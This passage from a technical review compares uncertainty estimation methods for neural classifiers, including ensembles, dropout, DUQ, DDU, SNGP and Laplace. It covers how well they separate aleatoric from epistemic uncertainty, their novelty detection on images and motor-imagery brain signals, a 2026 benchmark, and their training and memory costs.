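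The comparison slightly favours Bayesian methods. For methods that output many predictions, Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways of turning those predictions into a single uncertainty score and kept the best for each task. For most deterministic methods, they used only the standard score.

### Whether several predictions separate the two uncertainties

Dropout and ensembles seem to have an advantage over DUQ because their predictive entropy splits into an "aleatoric" part and an "epistemic" part, the mutual information. Mucsányi and colleagues checked whether the two parts rank images differently in twelve methods, including ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximation and SNGP.

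The rank correlation between the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Images with a high aleatoric estimate nearly always had a high epistemic estimate too, so the epistemic estimate added little information for these photographs.

One likely reason is that, for a given variance of the class score, mutual information is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is 250 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.999. Unless the variance is smaller for the ambiguous image by a similar factor, both parts are larger for that image. In the earlier Gaussian process calculation, the variance was lower where the classes mixed, and with many examples it was low enough to cancel this factor. The measured correlations suggest that this cancellation is less complete in trained networks.

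Some correlation would appear even with perfect estimates, because ImageNet has fewer training images in its ambiguous regions. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this unavoidable part from the correlation between the annotators' votes and the models' epistemic uncertainty, which was at most 0.45. They conclude that the formulas cause correlations above 0.78. This inference is weaker than it looks, because 0.45 may be close to the highest value the test could produce. Almost no score of any kind correlated with the votes much above 0.46, partly because a handful of votes is a noisy measure of ambiguity.

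A better argument comes from training on less data, which should raise epistemic uncertainty but hardly change aleatoric uncertainty. These are the average values on CIFAR-10 test images:

| Method | "Aleatoric", 10% of data | "Aleatoric", all data | "Epistemic", 10% of data | "Epistemic", all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.235 | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0.037 |
| Dropout | 0.209 | 0.055 | 0.103 | 0.037 |
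| Laplace | 0.272 | 0.107 | 0.181 | 0.070 |
| SNGP | 0.201 | 0.058 | 0.016 | 0.000 |

The supposedly irreducible part, aleatoric uncertainty, fell by about two thirds. A network trained on few examples spreads its probability across classes, and the formula counts each network's spread as aleatoric even when more data would remove it. SNGP is an extreme case because its samples hardly differed even with a tenth of the data, so the formula counted almost all of its uncertainty from limited data as aleatoric.

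Each part also did well at the task meant for the other. On ImageNet, the "aleatoric" part was almost always better than the "epistemic" part at detecting corrupted images, and the "epistemic" part matched the annotators' votes notably well. The first result depends on the choice of test, though. Blur and noise make an image unfamiliar and also remove information about what it shows, so both kinds of uncertainty should rise.

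This is consistent with the Dirty-MNIST result, where selecting digits by an ensemble's entropy picked ambiguous ones and selecting by its mutual information avoided them. Mutual information can separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones when the data contain many inputs that are only one or the other, but on ordinary photographs it mostly gives the same information as entropy.

Among Bayesian methods, ensembles may be the best at separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which ensembles did this better than dropout and two related methods, Flipout and DropConnect. This ranking does not show whether any of the methods separates the two well.

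Mucsányi and colleagues recommend using two different scores instead of splitting a single score into parts. Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of an ordinary softmax network had a rank correlation of only 0.15. DDU also uses two scores, so its poor novelty result on ImageNet is evidence against its density estimate, not against using two scores.

### Unfamiliar movements in brain signals

Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, tested novelty detection on much noisier data. A brain-computer interface (BCI) uses electrical activity recorded from the scalp to predict which movement someone is making or imagining. It should take no action when the user does something it wasn't trained to recognize. They left one of four movements out of training, then measured how well each method distinguished it from the other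 three. They repeated this for every movement and every user, except the first user in each dataset, whose recordings they used for tuning.

These are the median AUROC values on three datasets, which have 9, 12 and 62 people:

| Method | BNCI2014 | Schirrmeister2017 | Stieger2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Single softmax network | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
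| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.547 | 0.528 | 0.625 |
| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| DUQ | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.463 |

Mulder and colleagues found that, averaged over the datasets, dropout was significantly better than every other method, while the ensemble was not significantly better than a single softmax network. DUQ and DDU performed close to chance. On the largest dataset, they gave the unfamiliar movement lower uncertainty than the familiar ones slightly more than half the time.

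DUQ was also a poor classifier, which qualifies its result. On the largest dataset, its AUROC for telling the familiar movements apart was 0.594, against 0.912 for the ordinary network. A model that can barely distinguish the movements it was trained on has little chance of recognising a new one. Mulder and colleagues attached DUQ to the frozen features of an existing network, whereas van Amersfoort and colleagues trained the two together. Joint training made no statistically significant difference to novelty detection here.

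That explanation doesn't apply to DDU, which used the ordinary network's predictions. Mulder and colleagues had thought it might have an advantage on noisy and ambiguous data. They attribute its failure to the noise. When familiar signals vary so much, their distribution in feature space is hard to model, and many of them look unlikely. The small samples probably also contributed, since the first dataset has only about 108 training examples per movement for each person.

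The kind of novelty probably mattered too. Clothing looks very different from a digit, but an unfamiliar hand movement produces signals much like those of the familiar ones. A network trained on the left hand, the right hand and rest may give left and right similar probabilities when someone imagines moving both hands. Its entropy would then be high even though the features lie close to those of the training data. This would fit the finding that the both-hands movement was easier to detect than either hand alone, but it doesn't explain why rest was also easier to detect.

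With dropout and the ensemble, novelty detection worked better for people whose familiar movements the network classified well. On the largest dataset, the rank correlation between classification performance and novelty detection performance was 0.83 for dropout and 0.75 for the ensemble. For DUQ and DDU the correlation was slightly negative and not significant, so better classification did not go with better novelty detection.

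### Laplace, variational methods and the choice of score

The benchmark that Hofman and colleagues published in November 2026 adds more Bayesian methods. One is the Laplace approximation, which SNGP also uses. Others are variational networks, which learn a mean and a spread for each weight during training, and variational last layers, which do so only for the final layer. The benchmark uses abstention to test how well these methods detect errors, and it also tests how well they detect novelty. It doesn't test how well they detect ambiguity, and it leaves out DUE.

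The abstention column below gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of cases the model refuses. The other columns give AUROCs for OOD detection. "Near" datasets resemble the training data more than "far" ones do.

| Method | Abstention, ImageNet | Near, CIFAR-10 | Far, CIFAR-10 | Near, ImageNet | Far, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.927 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
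| Same, with temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| DUQ | – | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Variational network | 0.930 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Variational last layer | 0.917 | 0.812 | 0.861 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
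| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

The ensemble is the only Bayesian-style method here that beats the single network in every column. Laplace matches the ensemble on far ImageNet data but does worse than the single network on CIFAR-10. The variational network is second-best at abstention on ImageNet and worst at detecting far novelty on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by one number chosen on held-out data, does slightly better than the ensemble on near ImageNet data and adds almost no computation. This fits Gillis and Trappenberg's point about calibration.

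DDU is about as good as the ensemble on CIFAR-10. On near ImageNet data, its score is almost 0.1 below the single network's and close to the 0.675 that Mucsányi and colleagues measured with corrupted images. Both results fit the explanation that DDU has too few images per class to estimate its covariance matrices well, though it beats the single network on far ImageNet data.

DUQ does a little better than dropout on CIFAR-10 but worse on brain signals. This may be partly because the studies scored dropout's uncertainty differently. Mulder and colleagues used predictive entropy, while Hofman and colleagues used mutual information.

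The benchmark shows how much the choice of score matters. Hofman and colleagues applied another measure of epistemic uncertainty to the same ten trained networks. This measure takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class, considers every set of class probabilities within those limits, and subtracts the lowest entropy in that range from the highest. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.901 to 0.918 for near data and from 0.928 to 0.952 for far data. The gain on far data is larger than the gap between the ensemble and the single network.

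A poor choice of score can reduce performance far more. One alternative, which counts epistemic uncertainty as zero whenever all the sampled predictions agree on the most likely class, lowered SNGP's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN from 0.884 to 0.568. The same family of scores hardly changed abstention results, because abstention uses total uncertainty, which doesn't depend on the samples disagreeing.

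Hofman and colleagues also tested how well each method chose images to label. On CIFAR-10, DUQ's accuracy averaged 0.824 over the labelling rounds, compared with 0.843 for the ensemble, 0.817 for dropout and 0.794 for an ordinary network whose images were chosen at random. DUQ did much better here than on Dirty-MNIST, probably because CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous images to waste labels on. The ensemble leads partly because it is a better classifier whichever images it learns from.

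DUQ's average accuracy was only 0.202 on a table of measurements of printed letters, while an ordinary network with random labels reached 0.934. SNGP did nearly as badly as DUQ. DUQ had hardly learned the task, so the choice of labels can't be the main cause of its low accuracy. It ran with fixed settings, including the length scale of 0.1 that van Amersfoort and colleagues had tuned on images. The Bitcoin and Ethereum data are also tables, which makes poor training a more plausible explanation for DUQ's weak results there.

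On a second, synthetic tabular dataset, choosing points to label by scores that include ambiguity worked better than using purely epistemic scores, the reverse of the Dirty-MNIST result. Dropout reached 0.822 with total uncertainty and 0.655 with mutual information, and the ensemble reached 0.857 and 0.783. Random selection with an ordinary network did better than all of these, at 0.875. Hofman and colleagues suggest that labels near class boundaries are informative. That is reasonable if the network hasn't yet located the boundary, because more data would then reduce much of its entropy there. Avoiding high-entropy points helps only when a large share of them would stay ambiguous even with more data.

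### Costs in training and prediction

The methods use computation at different stages. The numbers of passes below are those used by Hofman and colleagues, Mucsányi and colleagues, and Mulder and colleagues, except for DUE's 32 samples, which come from its original experiments.

| Method | Training | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | One network, with a costly gradient penalty | One pass |
| DUE and SNGP | One network | One pass, then 32 to 1,000 samples from the last layer |
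| DDU | One network, plus one pass over the training data | One pass, then a density for each class |
| Last-layer Laplace | One network, plus a fit afterwards | One pass, then samples from the last layer |
| Dropout | One network | 50 to 100 passes |
| Variational network | One network, with a mean and spread for each weight | 100 passes |
| Ensemble | Five or ten networks | Five or ten passes |

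Dropout is among the methods that need the least computation to train and the most to make predictions. With 50 passes, each prediction takes ten times as much computation as one from an ensemble of five. The passes can run in parallel if the hardware has capacity, so a prediction may take less than ten times as long. Sampling only the last layer takes little computation. Dropout stores only one network, which is why Postels and colleagues could use it for segmentation when an ensemble was impractical.

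Hofman and colleagues trained a single model on ImageNet in about 3 hours and an ensemble-based one in about 25. On CIFAR-10, training took about 30 minutes and 5 hours, respectively. The ImageNet ensemble took less time to train than it normally would because all ten members started from the same pretrained network. That shared starting point probably also made the members more alike, and so less likely to disagree about unfamiliar images.

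DUQ's training time is less certain. In the original DUQ and DUE experiments, DUQ took 3.5 to five times as long to train as an ordinary softmax network, but Mucsányi and colleagues measured almost no difference per pass through the data, and about 12% more time for SNGP. Because DUQ's gradient penalty adds computation, the earlier figures seem more representative of its training time when the network itself is the bottleneck.

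Laplace approximations can run into memory limits. Mucsányi and colleagues used a last-layer version and had to move it to a larger GPU for ImageNet. The more exact method of computing its predictions would have needed about 450 gigabytes, so they used one that needed less memory.

A method that needs only one forward pass can still require a lot of memory and computation. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, DDU's covariance matrices contain about 4.2 billion numbers, which take 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Ten copies of the ResNet-50 itself take about 1 gigabyte. Computing all the class densities directly also requires about 4 billion multiplications per image, roughly as many as the network's forward pass. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 512 features, the matrices take only about 10 megabytes. Sharing one matrix among all the classes, as the Mahalanobis method does,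 would eliminate most of the memory needed for the matrices on ImageNet and might also improve the estimate.
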